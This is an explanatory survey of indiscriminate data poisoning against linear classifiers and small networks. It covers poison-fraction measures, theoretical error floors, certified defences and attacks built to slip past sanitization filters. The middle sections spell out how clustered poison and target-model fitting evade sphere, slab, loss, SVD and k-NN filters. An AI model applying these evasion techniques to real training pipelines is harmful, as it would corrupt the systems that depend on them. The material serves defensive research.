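# How test error grows with the fraction of poisoned training data

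## What is measured: poison fraction, test error and the gap between attacks and bounds

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Many systems train on material that outsiders supply, such as product reviews, social-media feedback or insurance claims, and an attacker may need only a user account to add bad examples. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs of every kind. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants mistakes on chosen cases or classes, and in a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when a trigger pattern appears in the input. Targeted and backdoor attacks can therefore leave the average error almost unchanged.

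The basic quantitative question about indiscriminate poisoning is how much extra error a given amount of poison can cause, and whether the error grows in proportion to the amount. Theoretical work on a version of this question began in 1985, when Leslie Valiant asked what a learning algorithm can still achieve if an adversary corrupts some of its examples. Experimental attacks on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) began with work by Biggio and colleagues in 2012.

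### The game

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, model data poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean training examples drawn at random from the population that the model will later face. The attacker sees these examples and adds εn more of any kind. The defender trains on the mixture, perhaps after filtering out examples that look unusual. The test error is the percentage of fresh, clean examples from the same population that the model gets wrong.

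The attacker can add examples but cannot alter or delete the clean ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that real services constantly take in new data, whereas changing stored records would require a break-in.

In other respects the rules favour the attacker, who knows the whole clean training set and exactly how the defender trains. This follows a security principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers, that a defence should not depend on secrecy. A determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, let the attacker see the test examples too. They concede that a real attacker might lack some of this information, but they want defences that hold up even against one who has it. These studies therefore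 measure the damage a very well-informed attacker can do, and one who knows less should expect to do less harm with the same attack.

### Two ways to count poison

The poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so ε = 3% means 3 bad examples on top of every 100 good ones. Other authors count the poison as a share of the whole training set. If λ stands for that share, then

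λ = ε / (1 + ε).

A poison fraction of 3%, measured relative to the clean data, is a 2.9% share of the whole training set, so the two measures barely differ. But a fraction of 30% is a share of 23%, and a fraction of 100% is a share of 50%, because the attacker has added as many points as there are clean ones. The poison fraction can also exceed 100%. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) mentions attacks on neural networks that needed that much to lower accuracy noticeably. Papers often report only a "poisoning rate", and the reader has to check the method to find out which measure it is.

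### Damage, leverage and four datasets

Damage is the test error after poisoning minus the test error after clean training, in percentage points. Leverage is damage divided by the poison fraction, ε. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23% with ε = 3%. The damage is 11 points and the leverage is 11/3, or about 3.7 points of error per point of poison. Leverage stays constant if damage grows in proportion to ε, and falls as ε rises if the attacker gets diminishing returns.

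Steinhardt and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both ran experiments on the same four datasets, including that film-review set. Each dataset has two classes, and the model in these experiments is a support vector machine (SVM) that separates them with a flat boundary. The clean errors are those Koh and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
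| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1s against 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs against fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | spam against ordinary e-mail | 4,137 | about 5,100 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | favourable against unfavourable reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

The features of MNIST-1-7 are pixels, those of Dogfish are the outputs of a neural network already trained to recognise images, and those of the two text sets record which words a document contains. MNIST-1-7 has about seventeen examples for every feature, while IMDB has more than three features for every example, so a model can far more easily fit IMDB's training data in ways that do not carry over to new reviews.

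### At least this much, at most this much

A defender wants to know the worst case, meaning the highest test error that any set of εn poisoned examples could produce. Nobody can compute it directly for realistic data. Each candidate set leads to a different trained model, so searching for the most damaging set requires a complete training run to evaluate each candidate. Koh and colleagues describe this problem as intractable to solve exactly.

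Researchers bound the worst-case test error from both sides. A successful attack gives a lower bound. One attack raised test error on IMDB to 23% with 3% poison, so the worst case under the same rules is at least 23%. A failed attack shows very little, because the attacker may have searched badly. A certificate is a calculation that covers every possible attack of a given size and gives an upper bound on the harm. It holds only under its assumptions, and it can be loose. The true worst case lies between the best attack and the best certificate, and when those are far apart, it can only be reported as a range.

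A further complication is that certificates for SVMs limit the loss, while the quantity of interest is the error rate. Error counts mistakes, and each mistake counts once. Loss is the penalty that training tries to make small, and for an SVM it is the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − margin),

where the margin is positive if the example falls on the correct side of the boundary and grows with its distance from it. An example with margin 2 costs nothing. One with margin 0.4 costs 0.6 although the model classifies it correctly, and one with margin −3 costs 4 although it is a single mistake. Since every mistake costs at least 1, the average hinge loss can never be lower than the error rate, and so a ceiling on the loss is also a ceiling on the error. It may be a high one.

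Test loss and test error can be only loosely related, as two attacks by Steinhardt and colleagues at ε = 30% show. On MNIST-1-7 the attack produced a test loss of 0.69 and an error of 40%. On Dogfish the loss was not much lower, at 0.59, but the error was only 22%. Koh and colleagues had their attacks maximise hinge loss because it changes smoothly enough to optimise, but such an attack can make a few examples very wrong when it could have made more of them slightly wrong.

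### A floor from learning theory

For the least favourable data, some damage is unavoidable whatever the defender does. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li considered examples that arrive one at a time, each with a probability λ of being controlled by an adversary who can replace it with anything. They proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below e once λ reaches e/(1 + e). The result holds for any amount of data and computing power, and for practically any family of rules that the method might be trying to learn.

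Solving for e turns the theorem into a floor on the error:

e = λ / (1 − λ).

Substituting λ = ε/(1 + ε) reduces the right-hand side to ε, so the guaranteed error is at least the poison fraction. This corresponds to a leverage of 1.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose that 97 of every 100 clean examples are of a common kind whose label is not in doubt, and 3 are of a rare kind that could be either all positive or all negative. For every 100 clean examples, the attacker adds 3 of the rare kind with the wrong label. The defender now has 3 rare examples marked positive and 3 marked negative, and would have exactly the same data if the opposite rule were true. Whichever label the defender chooses for the rare kind, it is wrong under one of the two rules, and the defender then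 misclassifies 3% of future inputs. Collecting more data does not help, because the tie persists at any sample size.

Kearns and Li's adversary is slightly weaker than a poisoner because it controls a random number of examples at random times, whereas a poisoner has a fixed budget of examples to corrupt. (Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for attacks with a budget and calls the other kind noise.) In a large sample, both control nearly the same fraction of the examples, so the error floor is still a useful benchmark for poisoning.

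In principle, a defender can also do about this well by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If there are 100 clean examples and 3 poisoned ones, and the true rule fits all the clean examples, it makes at most 3 mistakes. The chosen rule therefore also makes at most 3, so it gets at most 3 of the 100 clean examples wrong. If no rule fits the clean examples perfectly, the chosen rule makes at most 3 more mistakes on them than the best rule does. With enough data, the error on new inputs will be close to the error on the clean training examples.

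The IMDB experiment probably reached a leverage of 3.7 because it violates both conditions of that argument. An SVM minimises hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes, so a few poisoned examples with large penalties can outweigh many ordinary ones. And 25,000 reviews are not enough data for a model with 89,527 features. A leverage well above 1 therefore points to the training method or a shortage of data, since poison does not force that much error on every possible learner.

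Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that the floor applies to learners that must give one fixed answer for each input. A learner that may answer at random can toss a coin for the rare kind and be wrong half the time under either rule, which lowers the expected error to 1.5% in the example. Researchers already knew that no method could beat half the old floor, and Blanc constructed one that gets arbitrarily close to that limit with a reasonable amount of data. The fixed-answer floor also depends on a single input recurring often in the data. When no input is that common, a fixed classifier can approach half the floor too.

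The floor rises if the attacker can overwrite clean examples they choose. If the rare kind makes up 6 of 100 examples, mislabelling 3 of them creates the tie, and a fixed classifier then risks 6% error from a poison share of 3%. In general, the floor for fixed classifiers becomes 2λ, so it depends on whether a study adds poison or replaces clean data with it.

None of this predicts the damage on a particular dataset. Real data are rarely as unfavourable as the two-kinds example. Lu and colleagues list this as the first difference between the theoretical work and their experiments.

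### Random label flipping

The crudest attack in common use takes training examples at random and gives them wrong labels. Theory suggests that it should be weak. Diochnos goes through the standard argument for two classes, due to Angluin and Laird in 1988. If each label flips with probability η, a rule whose true error is R disagrees with the flipped labels at the rate

η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, the error on flipped data rises with R, so the best rule on clean data is still the best rule on flipped data. Random flips therefore impose no minimum test error, but they increase the number of examples that suffices by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Random flips do little because they are scattered, whereas the attacker in the two-kinds example put every bad label in the one place where it could create a tie.

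Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the effect of poisoning on all ten classes of MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. Their attack replaces labels without adding images, so each poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set whose labels were replaced. They used two linear models (logistic regression and an SVM) and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The last three columns give the damage in percentage points.

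| Dataset | Model | Clean error | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 9.95% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 16.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 5.25% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 17.05% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 23.35% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
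| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 15.45% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 1,600 bad examples beside 6,400 good ones, a poison fraction of 25%. For logistic regression on MNIST, leverage is then 0.28, down from 0.46 when only 5% of the labels are flipped. The linear models show the same diminishing returns throughout, and the highest leverage in the table is just under 1, for the SVM on Fashion-MNIST at the lowest rate. Small differences deserve little weight because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. The random forest's losses amount to only 4 to 15 of the 2,000 test images, so its apparent recovery at higher rates on Fashion-MNIST is probably noise.

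Steinhardt and colleagues also tried a version of label flipping that fits the rules of their game. It adds copies of clean examples with the opposite label, keeping only those that would pass the filter. This attack was much less effective than the one they had optimised against the same filter.

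## Certified bounds for linear classifiers: Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017

Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a certified upper bound on test loss that would also hold against attacks cleverer than label flipping. Their defender first discards examples that lie too far from the rest of their class, then trains a linear classifier on what remains. A filter like this is necessary because, without one, a single extreme example can in some cases move the model as far as the attacker likes.

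### The sphere and slab filters

Both filters start from the class centres μ₊ and μ₋, which are the average feature vectors of the positive and negative examples. The sphere filter keeps an example x with label y only if it lies within a set distance of its own class centre:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab filter considers only the direction that runs from one centre to the other. It keeps x if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y,

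where −y is the opposite label. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how far x has strayed from its own centre along the line between the two. The defender sets the thresholds r and s, for instance so that 30% of the data fall outside them. The slab is useful because a sphere around data with hundreds of features has to be wide. Genuine examples differ from their centre in many ways that have nothing to do with their class, and a sphere wide enough to hold them may also hold a point well on the wrong side of the other class.

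An oracle filter takes its centres from the true distribution of clean data, which the attacker cannot influence. No real defender has such a filter, but an attack that defeats it suggests that real defences may be vulnerable too. A data-dependent filter computes its centres from the full training set, including the poisoned points.

### Deriving the ceiling

Write L(θ) for the average hinge loss of a model θ on the n clean training examples. The derivation replaces the test loss with L(θ) and then adds the loss on the poison:

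test loss ≈ L(θ) ≤ L(θ) + (1/n) × (total loss on the poisoned examples).

The inequality holds because hinge loss is never negative. The right-hand side is the total loss that the defender's training minimises. The attacker chooses poison that passes the filter and makes this minimum as high as possible. M denotes the resulting value.

M is still hard to compute directly. Suppose instead that the defender had to commit to a model first, and the attacker could then choose poison to suit it. The attacker would do at least as well, so the value of this reversed game is never below M. It is also much easier to find. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best choice is to pile all εn examples on the one admitted point with the highest loss. Hence, for every θ,

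M ≤ U(θ) = L(θ) + ε × (highest loss of θ at any point the filter admits),

and the best ceiling is the lowest value of U(θ).

This bounds the test loss only if the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. Statistical theory guarantees that the two are close when the limit on the size of the model's weights is strict enough for the number of examples. The derivation also assumes that filtering barely changes the clean data, because M is calculated as if the defender trained on all the clean examples, whereas a real filter removes some. Steinhardt and colleagues expect this to matter little unless the filter is aggressive, but a threshold that removes 30% of the data may be aggressive.

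A single online-learning loop finds both the ceiling and an attack. Each round finds the admitted point where the current model's loss is highest, which gives U for that model. It then updates the model to reduce the combined loss on the clean data and that point. The ceiling is the lowest U from any round, and after εn rounds the points found form a poisoned set of exactly the permitted size.

Training on this set gives a total loss of at most M, so M lies between the attack's loss and the ceiling. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the attack's loss and the ceiling is at most the loop's average regret, which is how much worse its successive models did on average than the best single model chosen in hindsight. Average regret shrinks towards zero with more rounds, so on a large dataset the attack's loss is close to the ceiling. The proof requires a loss that is convex in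 the parameters, as hinge loss is for a linear model, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### The shape of the ceiling

How the ceiling grows with ε is deduced from the formula for U(θ), not measured in experiments. For a fixed filter, each model gives a straight line in ε that starts at the model's clean loss and has a slope equal to its largest loss on any point the filter admits. The best ceiling at any ε is the lowest of these lines. As ε grows, the lowest line changes from a steep one that starts low to flatter ones that start higher, so the ceiling rises more and more slowly.

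Two invented models show the effect. Model A has a clean loss of 0.05 and a worst admitted loss of 3, while model B has a clean loss of 0.12 and a worst admitted loss of 0.5.

| ε | Ceiling from A | Ceiling from B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | 0.125 | A |
| 3% | 0.140 | 0.135 | B |
| 30% | 0.950 | 0.270 | B |

The lines cross at ε = 2.8%. Below that, each additional percentage point of poisoned data raises the upper bound by 0.03, and above it by only 0.005. A's line is still a valid upper bound at ε = 30%, but it is higher than necessary.

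The error need not follow the same curve as the bound. In the experiments, the model began to fit the poisoned data only once the poisoned fraction was large enough. The added error can therefore start near zero and then rise quickly while the bound is flattening out.

### Results with an oracle filter

In the table below, the attacker faces the sphere and slab together. Leverage is calculated from the clean errors given earlier.

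| Dataset | Filter | ε | Error under attack | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | oracle | 30% | at most 4% | at most 0.11 |
| Dogfish | oracle | 30% | at most 4% | at most 0.09 |
| IMDB | oracle | 3% | 23% | 3.7 |
| MNIST-1-7 | data-dependent | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Dogfish | data-dependent | 30% | 22% | 0.7 |

With an oracle filter, the attacks in the study produced an error of at most 4% on the two image datasets. The certified ceilings are 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, so if the assumptions hold, even an unknown attack could not raise the error much further. Both ceilings correspond to a leverage below 0.3, well under the floor of 1 that Kearns and Li proved for the least favourable data, because here the classes are well separated and the filter is given their true locations. The optimised attack put most of its poison around a single point on the edge of the admitted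 region. An older method, which moves the poisoned points step by step to increase the test loss, was less effective and seemed to get stuck.

The 23% test error on IMDB is the result of an actual attack that added 750 reviews. The certified upper bound for text was much looser, partly because Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional word counts to make it computable, so it also covers documents that no attacker could submit. Their attack had to use whole word counts, and for IMDB they could only get these by rounding fractional solutions at random. Both the fractional counts and the random rounding widened the gap between the attack and the bound, and Koh and colleagues later found stronger attacks on IMDB and Enron.

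Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's vulnerability to poisoning to its many irrelevant words, which enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) uses the same idea in its model of the attack, where all poison must lie in a bounded set that a filter can shrink.

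### When the poison moves the filter

With a data-dependent filter, MNIST-1-7 is still safe up to ε = 5%, with a training loss of at most 0.12. At ε = 30%, the error reaches 40%, and the test loss is more than ten times what the attacker could cause against the oracle.

The attacker gains this much by moving the class centres. If the two classes are equally large and all the poison goes to one spot in one class, then 5% poison moves that class's centre 9% of the way to the spot, and 30% moves it 37.5% of the way. The sphere moves with its centre, so for a fixed radius r the poison can lie up to r(1 + 2ε) from the true centre, which is 1.6r at ε = 30%. The effect on the slab is worse because its direction is the line between the two centres. Moving one centre turns the whole slab, and a point far beyond the opposite class can end up inside it. In the attack on MNIST-1-7, almost all the poison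 sat at one such point.

The argument that the ceiling flattens therefore fails for this kind of filter, because the worst loss the filter admits is no longer a fixed slope but rises with the amount of poison. The MNIST-1-7 figures are consistent with this. Clean test loss was 0.03, so if training and test loss agree, the first 5 percentage points of poison each added at most about 0.018 to the loss. The next 25 each added at least 0.023 on average.

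The upper bounds for data-dependent filters are also less certain. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the worst poison needs at most four distinct points, which makes the calculation manageable, but they used random sampling to search for the best division of poison among those points. Their proof that the attack nearly reaches the upper bound does not apply to these filters.

### What the certificate leaves out

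Steinhardt and colleagues offer their method for testing defences at the design stage. The calculation needs the clean data, and a defender who has received a poisoned set cannot separate the clean points from the poisoned ones. Each certificate covers one dataset with one filter, so the 7% for MNIST-1-7 does not apply to other images. The method does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex, and an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum that the formula does not account for.

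### Certificates by voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the convexity requirement by changing the learner. They divide the training set into k disjoint parts, train a neural network on each part and let the networks vote. They assign each example to a part based on its content, so one added example can change only one vote. If 900 of 1,200 networks vote for one class and 100 for the runner-up, an attacker has to switch about 400 votes to the runner-up, so adding fewer than 400 examples cannot change the answer.

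This certificate applies to each prediction separately and requires no assumption about how the data are distributed. A defender can compute it from the poisoned set. If that set differs from the clean one by fewer than 400 examples, training on the clean set would have given the same prediction.

Certified accuracy at a given poison budget is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose classification no attack of that size can change. The next table gives the budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

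| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Budget at 50% certified accuracy | As ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

Splitting the training data into more parts forces an attacker to overturn more votes, but it leaves each network less data to learn from. With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2 examples. Each MNIST network trains on about 20 images when there are 3,000 parts.

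These figures are very loose limits on average error. With 0.85% poison, the MNIST certificate allows an error of 50%, up from 6.6%, which would be a leverage of about 51. For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the leverage would be over 1,000. The limits are loose partly because the certificate allows the attacker to use the whole budget on a different poisoned set for each test image, whereas an indiscriminate attacker must choose one set for all of them.

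*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of voting between the two leading classes. This raised certified accuracy by up to 3–4%, or by roughly 12–27% on a boosted version of the method.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict an input accurately, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N. If one example in m is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison. If the conjecture holds, the tolerable fraction is about 1/m, which depends on the difficulty of the task and does not grow as the defender collects more data.

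Wang and colleagues proved the relation for several idealised problems, including one where the examples of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. The relation is unproved in general. It also applies to an attacker who can delete examples as well as add them, and who targets one test input at a time.

If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, since N examples can be split into N/m parts, each with the m examples that the most efficient learner needs. Improving it then requires learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on more varied, automatically altered copies of the images. This roughly doubled the poisoning budget that voting could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

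### Is splitting the data necessary?

Splitting the training data works badly when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses the example of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers with seven classes. Dividing it into 281 parts leaves about four labelled papers in each. Dividing it into only 80 parts still cuts clean accuracy from about 79% to 40%.

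The usual voting certificate against label flipping assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many flips each network needs. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips with the training data split into 10 parts, and 173 with 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data kept some useful certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's method certified no test image beyond 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it does not cover attackers who add their own examples.

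### Bounding the training process

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) tried to certify ordinary training without votes. They keep an interval for every parameter of the network. At each training step, they work out the largest and smallest update that a given number of poisoned examples per batch could cause, and widen the intervals accordingly. After training, they certify a prediction if every combination of parameters in the intervals gives the same answer.

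They applied this to a model that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, fine-tuning it on a rare disease in batches of 6,000 images. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning. The intervals are loose because the calculation assumes the worst poison for every parameter separately, which no single attack can achieve. They are especially loose with more than two classes, and the method never did better than voting for label flips on MNIST.

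*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds random noise to every training update, which limits how much a few examples can change the distribution of trained models. Its certificates improve on earlier ones of this kind, but the defender has to train many models to compute them, and the noise can lower accuracy.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the poison, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack and proves that none is worse, so the certified bound equals the damage that attack causes. Like the 2017 study, the classification experiments use linear models and hinge loss. On a synthetic set of 100 training points, the solver could prove its answer optimal within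 an hour only for attacks that flipped five or fewer labels. For larger attacks, it still returned a valid upper bound on the damage.

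## Attacks that pass the filters: Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018–2022

The 2017 certificates for text were too loose to show how much harm an attacker could do to a spam or review classifier trained on filtered data. Koh and colleagues instead built attacks that raise test error whichever of several common filters the defender uses. They released the paper in 2018 and published the final version in 2022.

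### The five-filter test

The defender first applies one of five data-dependent filters, each of which discards the most unusual 5% of every class. The defender then trains a linear SVM with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits how far any single example can move the model.

| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Sphere | examples far from their own class centre |
| Slab | examples that stray too far along the line between the two centres |
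| Loss | examples that a model trained on the unfiltered data fits badly |
| SVD | examples far outside the few directions in which most of the data vary |
| k-NN | examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The attacker adds between 0.5% and 3% poisoned data without knowing which filter the defender uses. Koh and colleagues ran every attack against each filter and scored it by the smallest damage it did, so an attack fails if even one filter stops it. The filters are automatic rules for datasets too large for people to read. A poisoned e-mail only has to be a list of whole-number word counts, and a person might see at once that no real message could have produced it.

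### Why the filters fail

Three of the filters are sensitive to small groups of similar points, so an attacker can evade them by placing the poison in tight clusters. A poisoned example surrounded by copies of itself has very near neighbours, so the k-NN filter keeps it. A cluster can also create one of the main directions of variation, which the SVD filter treats as normal. Fitting a cluster reduces the total training loss more than fitting one isolated point, so the model tends to have lower loss on clustered poison, which helps it pass the loss filter.

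Clustering would be a poor strategy if it made the poison less effective, but Koh and colleagues proved that for a two-class SVM it costs the attacker nothing. A poisoned example with a margin below 1 pulls the model's weights in proportion to its feature vector x, with a sign set by its label. The total pull of m such examples from one class depends only on their sum:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m = m · x̄,

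where x̄ is their average. So m copies of the average example have the same effect as the m different ones. The average also passes the filter if the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Two distinct points, one per class, can therefore reproduce any attack with no more poison than the original. The theorem also covers logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss. It assumes that the filter stays fixed when the attacker rearranges the poison and that a point can be repeated a fractional number of times. A defender could throw out exact duplicates, but a little random variation in the copies gets around that.

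The sphere and slab filters depend on class centres, which a small cluster of poisoned examples hardly moves. With at most 3% poison, the attacker can therefore predict almost exactly where the boundary of the permitted region will lie and keep every poisoned example inside it. Recomputing the filters as the attack progressed raised the error on Enron by only a few points. The 2017 attack on MNIST-1-7, which turned the slab around, was allowed ten times as much poison.

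The loss filter is harder to plan for because it depends on the trained model, which the poison affects. Koh and colleagues first chose a target model with high test error but fairly low loss on the clean training data, then required the poison to have low loss under that model. If training produces a model close to the target, that model fits the poison well, and discarding high-loss examples does not remove the poison.

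This also corrected a weakness in the 2017 attack. That attack maximised the combined loss on clean and poisoned examples, and when ε is small, much of that loss can come from the poison. The defender's model then still fits the clean data but not the poison. Even with better handling of word counts, the 2017 attack reached only 10.0% error on Enron against the loss filter.

### Three attacks and their results

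The influence attack estimates how a small change in a poisoned example would alter the trained model, and repeatedly moves the example in the direction that raises the test loss. The KKT attack picks a target model and solves for poisoned examples that make that model the optimum of training. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimum must satisfy. The min-max attack uses the 2017 loop but also requires the poisoned examples to fit the target model.

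The next table gives the error under the most effective filter. "Updated" means the attacker recomputed the filters during the attack. Leverage is calculated from the clean errors given earlier.

| Dataset | ε | Attack | Test error | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1% | influence, updated | 13% | 10 |
| Enron | 3% | influence, updated | 21% or 23% | 6.0 or 6.7 |
| Enron | 3% | influence | 18.3% | 5.1 |
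| Enron | 3% | KKT | 22.5% | 6.5 |
| Enron | 3% | min-max | 23.7% | 6.9 |
| IMDB | 3% | KKT | 27.8% | 5.3 |
| IMDB | 3% | min-max | 29.2% | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 1% | influence, updated | 5% | 3.7 |
| Dogfish | 3% | influence, updated | 8% | 2.2 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 3% | min-max | 13.7% | 2.1 |

Koh and colleagues report 21% in their text and 23% in a caption for the same updated attack on Enron. The influence attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7, as the 2017 certificates would suggest. The ten-class MNIST model had an error of 7.5% when trained on clean data. On IMDB, the new attacks raised the lower bound on worst-case test error from 23% in 2017 to 29.2%.

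The updated influence attack has diminishing returns on Enron. The first percentage point of poison raised test error by about 10 points, and the next two together raised it by another 8 to 10. Error on Dogfish follows the same pattern at a lower level.

For comparison, Koh and colleagues tried a label-flipping attack that chooses which examples to flip and add. With ε = 3% and only the sphere filter, it raised error on Enron by 2 points, a leverage of about 0.7. Most of the damage an attacker can do therefore comes from controlling the features. The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron, the min-max attack 28 minutes and the KKT attack 27 seconds.

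The sphere filter was indispensable because it keeps out extreme points. The slab filter lowered test error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The k-NN and SVD filters had almost no effect on the attacks.

### Wrong guesses about the defender, and regularisation

All these results are for an attacker who knows how the defender trains. Koh and colleagues relaxed this assumption on Enron by letting the defender use logistic loss instead of hinge loss, or make a single pass through the data instead of training to the exact optimum. The attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. Poison that fits the expected model may fit the actual one badly, which lets the loss filter detect it.

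Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also varied the strength of the defender's regularisation over a hundredfold range while the attacker kept assuming the middle value. With the sphere filter, stronger regularisation generally raised the test error, although it limits the pull of each example and so might be expected to help the defender. At the weakest setting, the error was below 10% under the influence attack but still 22% under the min-max attack.

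Koh and colleagues' explanation is that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit the poison and the clean data at the same time, so it compromises between them and becomes less accurate on the clean data. They conclude that the attacks do not work by exploiting overfitting, since regularisation would then have reduced the damage. For Enron, at least, this suggests that the leverage above 1 has more to do with the hinge loss than with a shortage of data. Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter catch more poison, so a defender who relies on that filter faces a trade-off.

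*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found a similar tendency for poison that plants a trigger pattern. With about 1% of the data poisoned, increasing regularisation within a moderate range tended to make the attack more effective, although the relationship was not always monotonic.

### Why datasets differ so much

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya and colleagues ran the three attacks and a fourth on seven datasets, with ε = 3% and no filter. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage ranged from 2.4 to 33.1 points across datasets, which suggests that the data matter more than the choice among these attacks.

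To see why, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack in a simple case. Each example is a single number, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and poison may lie anywhere between −u and u. The classifier chooses a threshold and which side of it to call positive. The best attack puts mislabelled examples at the ends of the permitted range. If u is large enough, their loss outweighs that of the clean data and the classifier swaps its two sides, so an error of 2% on clean data becomes 98%. Otherwise the poison can only shift the threshold. The swap is harder to cause when the classes are narrow and widely separated. Fewer clean examples then lie near the threshold, so shifting it also misclassifies fewer of them.

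For data with many features, they measured the same quantities along the direction that the cleanly trained classifier uses to separate the classes. "Separation" is the distance between the class averages in that direction, "spread" is the standard deviation within the classes, and "size" is the width of the region where the attacker may place poison. For hinge loss, the worst-case error then satisfies

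error ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + size).

This is one of the straight lines from the 2017 derivation, for the clean model with a looser slope. Good separation and small spread reduce the first term, and a small permitted region limits the second.

The table gives their SVM results. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of examples nearest the clean boundary. Adult contains census records.

| Dataset | Clean error | Damage at ε = 3% | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
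|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6s against 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4s against 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

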